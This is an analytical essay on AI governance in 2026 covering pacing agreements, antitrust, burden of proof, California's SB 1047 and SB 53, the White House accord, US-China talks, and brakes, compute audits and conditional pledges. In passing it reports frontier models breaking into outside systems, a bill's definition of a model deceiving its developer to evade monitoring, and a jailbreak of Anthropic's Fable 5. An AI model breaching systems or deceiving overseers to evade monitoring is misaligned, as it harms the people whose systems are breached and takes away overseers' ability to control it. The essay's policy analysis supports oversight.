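On September 9, Lehane (2026) said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI would work with other frontier developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support". Lehane also called for shared safety bars for when development should slow or stop, and said OpenAI had previously slowed or stopped work when it could not make a system safe enough.

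Amodei's essay followed three days later. According to *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026), its three steps are: embedding outside evaluators, having companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and working with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed the essay's direction, but they did not all want the same plan. Hassabis wanted an industry-funded standards body, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Musk had suggested that summer that competitors spend a week or two reviewing one another's models before release, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). A competitor has the skill to find a flaw and a reason to report it, but also a reason to exaggerate it. Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed deliberate pacing but objected to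 a handful of companies controlling it.

Altman wrote that progress would still be rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be". None of the statements set a speed, a date or a penalty, and the White House accord later that month did not limit speed either.

Two executives dissented. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, wrote that every developer already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at the pace needed to train its models safely, and that companies face significant liability if they cause harm. His argument requires each company to bear all the harm it causes, but a company can't pay out more than it owns, and nobody could collect damages after the worst catastrophes. Meta's chief scientist had signed a letter in July saying that competitive pressure pushes developers to move faster than is safe.

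Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, said that market forces were enough and that no new laws were needed. Nvidia sells chips to the companies in the race, so a slowdown could hurt its sales, just as calling for one might help a developer that is ahead. Neither motive shows who is right. Nvidia's position matters less to a pact than Meta's, because Nvidia does not build the leading models. If Meta stays out, the others have to decide whether it is close enough behind them to undermine the agreement. They could not ignore a developer six months behind, though one two years behind could race for a long time before it threatened them.

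### Antitrust law

Competition law makes a firmer agreement risky. A pact among AI companies to delay their models would restrict what customers can buy, which is how a cartel harms them. A safety motive may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, and rejected the society's argument that the ban protected public safety.

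Mowshowitz reports that Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, expected a coordinated slowdown to raise many issues, including antitrust. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety.

Altman is probably right about measures that a company takes alone, such as admitting evaluators or delaying its own model. A joint promise to start no large training run before March would be harder to defend under competition law, but specific promises like that are the ones that would reassure a rival. The law therefore pushes companies towards vague public statements, which are legally safer but less useful for building trust. It also gives weight to the suspicion that a slowdown would protect the leaders' positions, since preventing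 such arrangements is one of its purposes.

### Whether anyone has slowed down

Several developers restrained themselves in 2026, but each acted on its own. OpenAI paused training, and Anthropic delayed pretraining. ABC News reports that OpenAI also put off going public that year while it continued its safety efforts. That delay may ease pressure from investors, but it does not slow research. The clearest case of one company matching another is OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators, which came soon after Anthropic's, though admitting evaluators does not by itself slow development.

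By early December there was still no joint limit on training or research. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released stronger models in November, and METR's central estimate put Anthropic's recent progress at about double its earlier pace. Progress might have been faster still without the September statements, but rivals can't observe how fast a company would otherwise have gone. If OpenAI promises to go slower than it could, Anthropic can't tell whether it has kept that promise.

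## Persuading governments to act before the danger is proved

A government can demand a developer's records and punish anyone who falsifies them, so it could find out how fast Anthropic or OpenAI is actually developing AI. It could also impose the same rule on every developer without breaking competition law. A cautious developer therefore has good reason to take its warning to officials. But officials must justify using these powers, and how strong the evidence must be depends on who has to supply it.

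### Who has to prove what

Whoever carries the burden of proof, the duty to supply the evidence that a decision requires, loses when the evidence is ambiguous. American drug law puts this burden on the manufacturer, which must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Congress put the burden on the government for industrial chemicals already on the market. From 1976 to 2016, the Environmental Protection Agency had to show, before restricting such a chemical, that it posed an unreasonable risk and that no less burdensome remedy would be enough. The agency spent ten years on its case against asbestos, a known cause of cancer, and banned most uses in 1989. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban two years later.

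In the earlier example, after three odd test runs, Alder put the chance that its model was dangerous at 25 percent, while the government put it at 3 percent. If the law lets officials stop a model only when it is more likely than not to be dangerous, Alder's model goes ahead whichever estimate they accept. If the law instead requires the developer to show that the chance is below 1 percent, officials block the model on either estimate.

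American developers don't need a federal licence to train or release an AI model, so anyone who wants to stop a model has to justify stopping it. A developer that calls for binding safety rules is asking officials to shift part of that burden of proof onto it and its rivals.

### The precautionary principle

The usual argument for shifting the burden of proof is the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference on the environment, contains a mild version. It says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out only one excuse for doing nothing. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists issued in 1998, goes further and puts the burden on whoever proposes the risky activity.

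Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including inaction. A regulator that blocks a drug until it is certainly safe lets people die of the disease. Applied to AI, the principle would forbid both building a model that might escape control and a pause that might delay cures or let an authoritarian country take the lead.

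Sunstein still thinks regulators should take special measures against catastrophes whose probability they can't estimate, provided they also consider what the measures cost. This approach suits AI better, but it doesn't resolve a dispute in which both sides fear a catastrophe. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind a rival.

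Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote that warning but still argue for precaution. They think it would be foolish to ignore the danger, even for someone who thinks it probably isn't real, and they note that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They respond to the fear of falling behind by arguing that a country that races can still lose, and that racing adds the risks of war and of losing control. This is a good answer to officials who treat racing as the safe choice, but a weaker one to those who think their rival will race regardless.

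### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, written by more than 100 experts and backed by some 30 countries, calls the officials' problem an "evidence dilemma". According to its second edition, from February 2026, AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait.

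One response is to ask for better evidence before imposing burdensome rules. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, wants regulators to intervene only against "proven, empirical risks at the frontier". Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, finds support in an essay Amodei had just published. In it, Amodei criticised people who called for "extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them", and asked for rules that impose the least burden necessary. Eight months later he was asking for the whole frontier to slow down. He says that events over the summer changed his mind, which is a respectable reason, but anyone who thinks he hasn't met his earlier standard can still hold him to it.

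Bommasani and colleagues (2025) make a more moderate case in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*. They want policy to draw on evidence and help produce more of it. Governments could encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose their safety practices, monitor harm afterwards, and protect outside researchers who probe the models.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distrust calls for "evidence-based" AI policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* notes that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. It also argues that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. If officials need proof before they can require a company to disclose anything, and only the company has that proof, they may never get it.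 The paper therefore argues that regulation should first aim to make AI risks easier to identify and study, and it lists 15 measures that would help, including model registration, independent risk assessments and whistleblower protections.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both call for governments to require more disclosure now. Frazier, too, wants laws to require rigorous data-gathering. They still differ on what to do in the meantime, and on whether missing evidence should count in a company's favour when the company decided what evidence to collect.

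The earlier example shows how much such measures can be worth to a sceptic. The government put the chance of danger at 3 percent and refused a slowdown that would lose 1 unit of value for certain and save 10 if the danger was real. Suppose it could require a test that flags 80 percent of dangerous models and 5 percent of harmless ones. The test would flag about 7 models in 100, and a flagged model would have a 33 percent chance of being dangerous, enough to justify slowing down. Slowing down only for flagged models would save 0.24 units on average and lose 0.07, so the test is worth up to about 0.17 units to a government that was right to refuse the slowdown without the test.

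The test result has to arrive in time. If slowing down by then would save only 3 units instead of 10, acting on it would lose as much as it saved, so the test would be worthless.

### What California rejected in 2024 and accepted in 2025

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from very large AI models, in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. On September 29, 2025, he signed SB 53, another bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener.

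| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Publish one and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down completely | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
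| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used for training, 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

Both bills protected whistleblowers. The most important provisions dropped from the later bill were the ban on releasing dangerous models, the shutdown requirement and the audits. The ban would have required somebody to judge, before any harm had happened, whether a risk was unreasonable, and that judgement is hard to defend when the evidence is ambiguous. A company can publish its plan and report incidents whether or not its models turn out to be dangerous.

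Newsom's veto message partly supports this reading. He objected to a solution not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, though he also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he also objected that the bill singled out models for their size and cost when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. SB 53, which he later signed, also covers only large models, so this objection evidently mattered less to him when the bill placed lighter requirements on developers.

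Between the two bills, Newsom also convened a working group of experts. The group recommended disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting in a June 2025 report, with Bommasani among the lead writers. It observed that people could reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do great harm without seeing one explode. The report and a year of faster progress in AI probably made SB 53 easier to sign, so comparing the two bills doesn't isolate the effect of asking for less.

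SB 53 is stronger than its modest penalties suggest because it lets the state enforce a company's published plan. But each company writes its own plan, and if its promises to delay cover only unlikely situations, as Anthropic's do, the state has little to enforce when a close race begins.

### Why a government may believe the warning and refuse

IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* quotes a speech that Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, drafted in July 2026. He wrote that AI's effects on the country "could be catastrophic" and that "we're not putting this genie back in the bottle". Warner had already introduced a bill to test frontier models before deployment. He doesn't need more evidence of danger, so a developer that wants him to support a slowdown has to persuade him that slowing down is possible.

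The main reason American officials give for not acting before the danger is proved is rivalry with China. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described a race for "global dominance", and according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the White House believed that leaving companies alone was the best way to win it. On this view, the United States has even more reason to develop a technology first if that technology is frightening.

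Rendall and colleagues question whether China is racing the United States to superintelligence. They see little public sign of it, and they cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States almost entirely constructed the story of a race. They also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which a government wholly committed to a race would be unlikely to do. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, since a secret programme would leave few public signs and a government can change course. Rendall and colleagues also warn that talking about a race could start one.

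Developers helped to spread this story. Zuckerberg wrote in August 2026 about the importance of slowing geopolitical rivals, and Amodei wrote in a September essay that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world. An official who believes Amodei's warning about China has a reason to reject his case for slowing AI development.

Governments also resist slowing AI development because they want economic growth. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it’s taking off", according to the R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025). Some politicians dislike even mild measures. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas called official guidance documents on AI "something out of Orwell", according to IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*. Most of the benefits of a slowdown would also come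 after the next election, and voters can't see that a catastrophe was prevented.

Governments also depend on the companies for expertise. In the summer of 2026, the US administration wrote a voluntary framework for vetting new models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft and sent in edits, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). In August, the administration announced that it had finished the document but did not disclose its contents. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy. The government had also weakened its own ability to check what companies told it. Rendall and colleagues write that the dismissals of early 2025 hit most federal employees working on AI, including on its safety.

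Governments' distrust of AI developers and their dependence on developers' expertise make each other worse. Officials who suspect a developer of seeking regulatory capture need their own experts to check its warning, but the people who understand the newest models mostly work for the developers. An official who can't check a warning can reasonably ignore it. Following it blindly would be worse if the developer is in fact seeking regulatory capture.

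### The model Washington did stop

The US government did act on ambiguous evidence once in 2026, and Anthropic was the one demanding better proof.

Washington's attitude had begun to change in the spring. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, after Anthropic's Mythos showed how well AI could find security flaws. On June 2, President Trump signed an order inviting, but not requiring, developers to let the government examine new models before release. According to Jewish World Review, the signed version allowed up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

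Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued its compulsory order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. News reports that Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 because of the government's order are accurate, though the order applied only to foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

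Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the national security concern. It understood that somebody had shown officials a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic says this turned up a few minor, known flaws that other companies' public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new frontier releases.

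The department lifted the controls on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). The reasons for the reversal are unclear. The Next Web mentions industry criticism and fear that foreign rivals would gain ground, but describes this as analysis. It also treats a reported link between the order and a Chinese group as unconfirmed.

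The episode shows that a government can act on weak proof, but this case had advantages that a general slowdown lacks. Officials already had the legal power, the danger looked like a familiar kind of security breach, and only one company had to stop. Officials could also reverse the decision quickly, and they did.

Anthropic's complaint was reasonable too. It said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". But facts about frontier models are often ambiguous, and officials who had to prove their case would often have to let a dangerous model through. Anthropic wanted a law granting these powers while objecting to the first rough use of them. The two positions are consistent, but officials could easily conclude that the company supports strict rules only when they don't apply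 to it.

### From a "hoax" to guardrails

On September 14, two days after Amodei's pacing essay, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. That same day, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft from Senate negotiators that would give the government that power.

Congress passed no AI safety legislation in September 2026. John Kennedy, a Republican, failed to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). By September 29, bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). At the end of the month, a Republican objection also blocked an AI safety bill from Warner (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety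 bill after Republican objection*, 2026).

These defeats are weaker evidence of the Senate's opinion than they seem. Unanimous consent lets senators pass a bill without a full debate, but a single objection blocks it, so an objection doesn't show whether 1 senator or 60 opposed the bill. A measure with opponents has to compete for the Senate's time, which is scarce before an election.

The White House offered an alternative on September 29. Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out what it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

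- Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it breaks into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

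The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord states that turning these measures into law may eventually make sense, but it creates no new legal requirements, penalties or limits on the pace of AI development. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Vance also praised working with the companies rather than regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

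Both sides could sign because the text left their disagreement open. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The four layers of control could catch a company that neglects its own procedures. Basu notes that, on the same day, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. An independent board committee might have heard about those warnings earlier. But companies could comply with every layer and still race. In Gan's model, audits without a limit on speed do not slow the race.

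Trump's language softened in the autumn. He announced a task force on AI in October, and Reuters reported that in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. He had come to accept that AI needs careful management, but not falling far behind China was still his main condition for acting.

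Democrats won both houses of Congress that month and will take control in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis by the newsletter Transformer, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The election did not resolve the ambiguity in the safety evidence, however, and a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

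### China's answer

China rejected the developers' call within days. TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*, a feature that shares its title with the employees' July letter, reports that it described the call as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI.

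This criticism attacked the developers' motives and left open whether AI is dangerous. Amodei gave China grounds for suspicion when he wrote in his essay that pacing need not sacrifice the American lead and warned against a Chinese one. A Chinese official could read this as a request to accept second place permanently. Amodei can't easily tell Washington and Beijing different things, because both read the same essay.

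Trump also used the rivalry with China to reject a slowdown. TechRadar quotes him as saying that the United States was leading China "and, frankly, I want to keep it that way". The two governments' public statements would fit either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

After a summit in September, the US government announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on October 2 that Trump had turned down calls for cooperation on safety despite that progress. In November, Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

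Treasury Secretary Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included that agreement. None of the reported outcomes limits how fast either country develops AI. On November 19, a new American rule restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres.

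An incident channel between the United States and China is still useful to a cautious developer. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, officials could use the channel to find out quickly whether it was an attack or an accident. Neither country would have to slow down to take part. The channel could also provide evidence that doesn't come from American companies. Rendall and colleagues similarly think joint safety research might succeed where limits on development fail, because it would make either country's AI safer, whichever finished first.

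### Acting on an unproved danger in 1987

Governments can act on ambiguous evidence, as they did with the Montreal Protocol. Countries signed this treaty on September 16, 1987, to protect the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. It required industrial countries to freeze their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and to halve it by the end of the 1990s.

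The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Later estimates of the damage varied widely. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual ozone loss of about 16 percent, but in 1984 it predicted only 2 to 4 percent. In May 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1970s.

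This "ozone hole" was alarming but hard to interpret. No model had predicted it, and some scientists attributed it to air movements or the solar cycle. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, writes in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the negotiators left it out of their deliberations because its cause was unclear. Aircraft were gathering the measurements that tied it to chlorine as the diplomats finished their work, and scientists announced the first results two weeks after the signing.

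DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised in the mid-1970s to stop making them if credible evidence showed that they threatened health. For a decade it maintained that the evidence fell short, and it cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely. In September 1986, it supported an international limit, but on March 4, 1988, its chairman told three senators that it still opposed a complete phase-out. On March 15, an international panel led by NASA reported that CFCs were the likely cause of the Antarctic ozone hole and that ozone levels were also falling over the northern hemisphere. DuPont announced on March 24 that it would stop making CFCs.

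Governments and the leading producer thus accepted a large cut while the evidence was ambiguous, and accepted elimination only once it was much clearer. The ambiguity limited how much they would do but did not stop them from acting. California's choice between SB 1047 and SB 53 was similar, though SB 53 requires far less than halving an industry's output.

A developer can't assume that AI will follow the same course, because the ozone negotiators had an easier problem. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reports an American estimate that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of over $3.5 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The estimated benefits were still over $1.3 trillion if no other country cut CFCs. The United States therefore had good reason to act alone, whereas American officials in 2026 think that slowing AI development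 alone would give China the lead.

DuPont also had less to lose than an AI developer does. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, and it could hope to sell the substitutes. An AI developer that stops building frontier models has no obvious replacement to sell. Refrigerators still work with a different coolant, but a country that settles for weaker AI gives up some of the economic and military power it wanted.

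Scientists with no stake in CFCs measured ozone from the ground, from aircraft and by satellite, and anyone could check their figures. Much of the best evidence about AI, however, is held by the companies developing it, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative about the acceleration of Anthropic's research.

The industry faced similar distrust, however. Benedick recounts that some Europeans suspected American producers had secretly developed substitutes and wanted a treaty so they could sell them. The negotiations survived this, probably because governments could judge the science and the proposed cuts without trusting DuPont.

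The signatories also did not have to settle in 1987 how deep the cuts should eventually be, because they agreed to review the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, in light of new science. At the 1990 review, in London, they replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000.

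## Choosing a request that does not depend on proof

Like the Montreal negotiators, a cautious AI developer can ask for a step that others will accept on the evidence they already have. A government that puts the chance of danger at 3 percent will refuse a pause, but it may well accept an outside audit, which doesn't require it to agree that the developer is right.

### Eight requests compared

Requests differ in how much a listener has to believe before agreeing, how much everyone loses if the danger is imaginary, and whether companies still have a reason to race afterwards. The entries below are rough judgements, and a badly drafted audit law could easily do more harm than a brief limit on the pace of AI development.

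| Request | What the listener must believe | Loss if there is no danger | Effect on the reason to race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish test results | The models deserve study | Small | Almost none |
| Outside audits | Companies may misjudge their own models | Small to moderate | Little, though rivals can trust one another more |
| Shared incident reports | Accidents may happen | Small | Almost none |
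| Build the means to slow down later | There is a small chance of needing them | The price of building them | None until someone uses them |
| Conditional pledge ("we will if they will") | A stated result would be alarming | None unless a false alarm triggers it | Strong if it binds every serious rival |
| Approval before release | Releasing an unproved model is too risky | Harmless models arrive late | Weaker race to release, but the race inside companies continues |
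| Speed limit | The present pace is too fast, for whatever reason | Benefits arrive months later | Smaller gain from racing for those it covers |
| Immediate pause | The danger is serious and near | Large | Removed for those who stop, stronger for those who don't |

The requests that need the least evidence do the least to slow the race. The brake and the conditional pledge are partial exceptions, because they require little now and become demanding only if alarming evidence turns up.

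Even a modest request can depend on proof because of how it defines its terms. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a House bill, counts a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring as a critical safety incident, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". A company that thinks the model merely misread an instruction could decide that it has nothing to report. A duty to report every case in which a model breaks into an outside system would leave less to argue about.

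### What a brake is worth before anyone needs it

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, which The Next Web described as agreeing on a brake before the industry needs one. Anthropic made the call in *When AI builds itself*, which The Philadelphia Inquirer attributes to Jack Clark, a co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who heads the company's research institute. The company said that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025, and warned that AI might come to build its own successors. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls the ability to slow or pause "capability restraint". Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

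Suppose the brake, meaning the legal powers, inspectors and monitoring software, costs 1 unit to build. Suppose also that there is a 20 percent chance that clear evidence of danger appears later, and that a ready brake would then save 50 units. The brake is worth 0.2 × 50, or 10 units, on average, so building it now gains 9. It would be worth building if the chance of such evidence were anything above 2 percent.

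That low threshold means the request suits sceptics. A government that puts the chance of danger at 3 percent should see at most about a 3 percent chance of clear and reliable evidence of it. Three percent of 50 is 1.5, so the government should still build the brake, although it would be right to refuse a pause. The Internet Governance Project disputes that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. To reject the brake on these numbers, it would have to be more than 98 percent sure that no clear evidence of danger will ever appear.

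This calculation assumes that having a brake ready saves 50 units more than improvising one after the evidence appears. If an improvised brake would still save 30 of the 50, having one ready would save only another 20. It would then be worth 4 units, for a net gain of 3. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects improvisation to go badly. He thinks that politicians without a prepared method will choose a blunt measure, such as shutting down a company or two or banning new models.

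The calculation also depends on the evidence arriving in time, officials being able to verify a slowdown, and somebody using the brake. If each of these has an even chance, independently of the others, the brake has a one in eight chance of working when it is needed. Its value then falls from 10 units to 1.25, which barely covers its cost. If each has a 40 percent chance, the value falls to 0.64 units, which is less than the brake costs.

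Recent experience gives reason to doubt that a slowdown would start in time. Anthropic has admitted that it noticed an acceleration in its own research only afterwards, and OpenAI's leaders did not understand the warning signs before the Hugging Face breach. A slowdown that takes a year to start would be little use against a problem that people recognise a month before it becomes serious. Officials with the power to slow development may also be reluctant to use it while the stock market depends on AI. A law could help by making the slowdown start automatically at a stated measurement unless officials vote to stop it, because delay and disagreement would then let the slowdown go ahead.

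### Checking that a rival has really slowed down

Even brief secrecy can undo a common pace, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so a joint slowdown needs a way to check on rivals. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose making the use of computing power visible. Each company would log who ran each job on its chips and for how long, then classify the jobs by whether they helped make models more capable. It would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them.

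In the proposal's example disclosure, 64 percent of a company's computing goes to capability research and 19 percent to serving customers. The second part of the proposal is to cap the research share. By the proposal's rough estimate, a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by a year. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. If total computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a company that drops from 64 to 15 percent stays about 12.5 months behind the research computing it would otherwise have had.

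A tighter cap needs more thorough checking. Suppose auditors can account for all but 5 percent of a company's chips. If the cap allows 60 percent of the chips to be used for research, the hidden chips let the company do about 8 percent more research than allowed. If the cap is 15 percent, they let it do a third more.

Classification is harder than counting. Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define capability research precisely and that there are many edge cases. For example, work on making a model follow instructions better may make it both safer and more useful. Leicht thinks limits of this type are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that they are also fairly easy to game.

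Scientific American notes that frontier AI's dependence on massive computing infrastructure complicates monitoring and enforcement. Large data centres are difficult to hide, but an inspector who finds one still has to learn what its chips are doing. This is harder across borders, since a Chinese company may not let an American auditor read its logs. Domestic companies could start publishing audited figures now without agreeing about the danger, and this would make any later limit quicker to enforce.

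### How a conditional pledge works

In a conditional pledge, a developer promises to stop if others do. Alaga and Schuett worked out an early version for the Centre for the Governance of AI in *Coordinated pausing* (September 2023).

Alaga and Schuett's scheme starts when a frontier model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Its developer stops training that model and any similar ones, restricts access to similar models already on sale, and stops publishing related research. The developer or an auditor then notifies the other developers, who do the same with their own similar models. Alaga and Schuett want a very high threshold because a joint pause is intrusive, but not so high that it misses dangerous models. They don't specify the exact threshold or what makes two models "similar", so a company whose revenue was at stake could spend months arguing about either.

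A pledge that takes effect only when every frontier developer has signed gives each of them a veto. If five developers each independently have an 80 percent chance of signing, there is a 33 percent chance that all five sign and a 74 percent chance that at least four do. Having all five would be ideal, but settling for four makes sense if the fifth is far behind.

Compliance could rest on public pressure and whistleblowers, on a contract with penalties, on a single auditor who tests every company's models, or on a law. Alaga and Schuett doubted that developers would sign a binding contract, and pointed out that a company could break one and pay the fine. They found the single auditor particularly promising. It would apply the same tests to every company and could pass on warnings without direct contact between them, which might ease the antitrust problem. If companies chose different auditors,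 a developer that was behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

Work resumes when the model passes a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett suggest setting higher than the danger threshold. Somebody other than the companies should probably decide when the model has passed, because companies whose own models never failed will want to restart first. A practical pledge would also have to cover what happens if a member leaves or an outsider overtakes the group.

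A binding pledge can work even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example with a 10 percent danger, Alder and Birch each expected 6 units if both held back and 3.6 if both raced, but a company that raced alone expected 7.2. If the pledge binds neither company unless both sign, and both would keep it, each chooses between 6 and 3.6. Birch might still sign and cheat. If an auditor would catch it with probability q, and both companies would then race, Birch can expect 7.2 − 3.6q units from cheating. Any q above one third makes this less than 6, so even an auditor who would miss cheating more often than not can be enough to deter it.

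The same numbers show why competition authorities distrust such pacts. If there were no danger, the two companies would each earn 6 by holding back and 4 by racing, so they would still want the agreement. An outsider therefore needs some further reason to believe that the agreement's purpose is safety.

Since 2023, developers have adopted parts of this scheme, but not the joint pause. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below them. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, said its members had agreed to share information about threats and worrying capabilities. Neither agreement obliges one company to stop because of what another has found, and OpenAI was alone in pausing when it stopped training in the summer of 2026.

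Some later policies reverse the idea behind coordinated pausing, in which a dangerous model at one company makes the others more careful. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without proper ones.

The common auditor is now closer to existing. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought that only ARC Evals could do the job. That organisation, now called METR, has since investigated OpenAI's agents and assessed Anthropic's research, but neither company has announced that it would stop work because of what METR found at the other. Anthropic's call in June adds a condition for joining. Fortune (2026) quotes it as supporting a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stop on the same terms. The trigger was much vaguer, since there is no agreed way to measure whether AI is improving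 itself faster than society can manage.

### Making the developer prove safety

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to write safety cases. An AI developer might argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, that its safeguards would hold if the model had one, or that the model would not misuse such an ability. A reviewer looks for gaps, and if the argument fails, the developer is not allowed to proceed.

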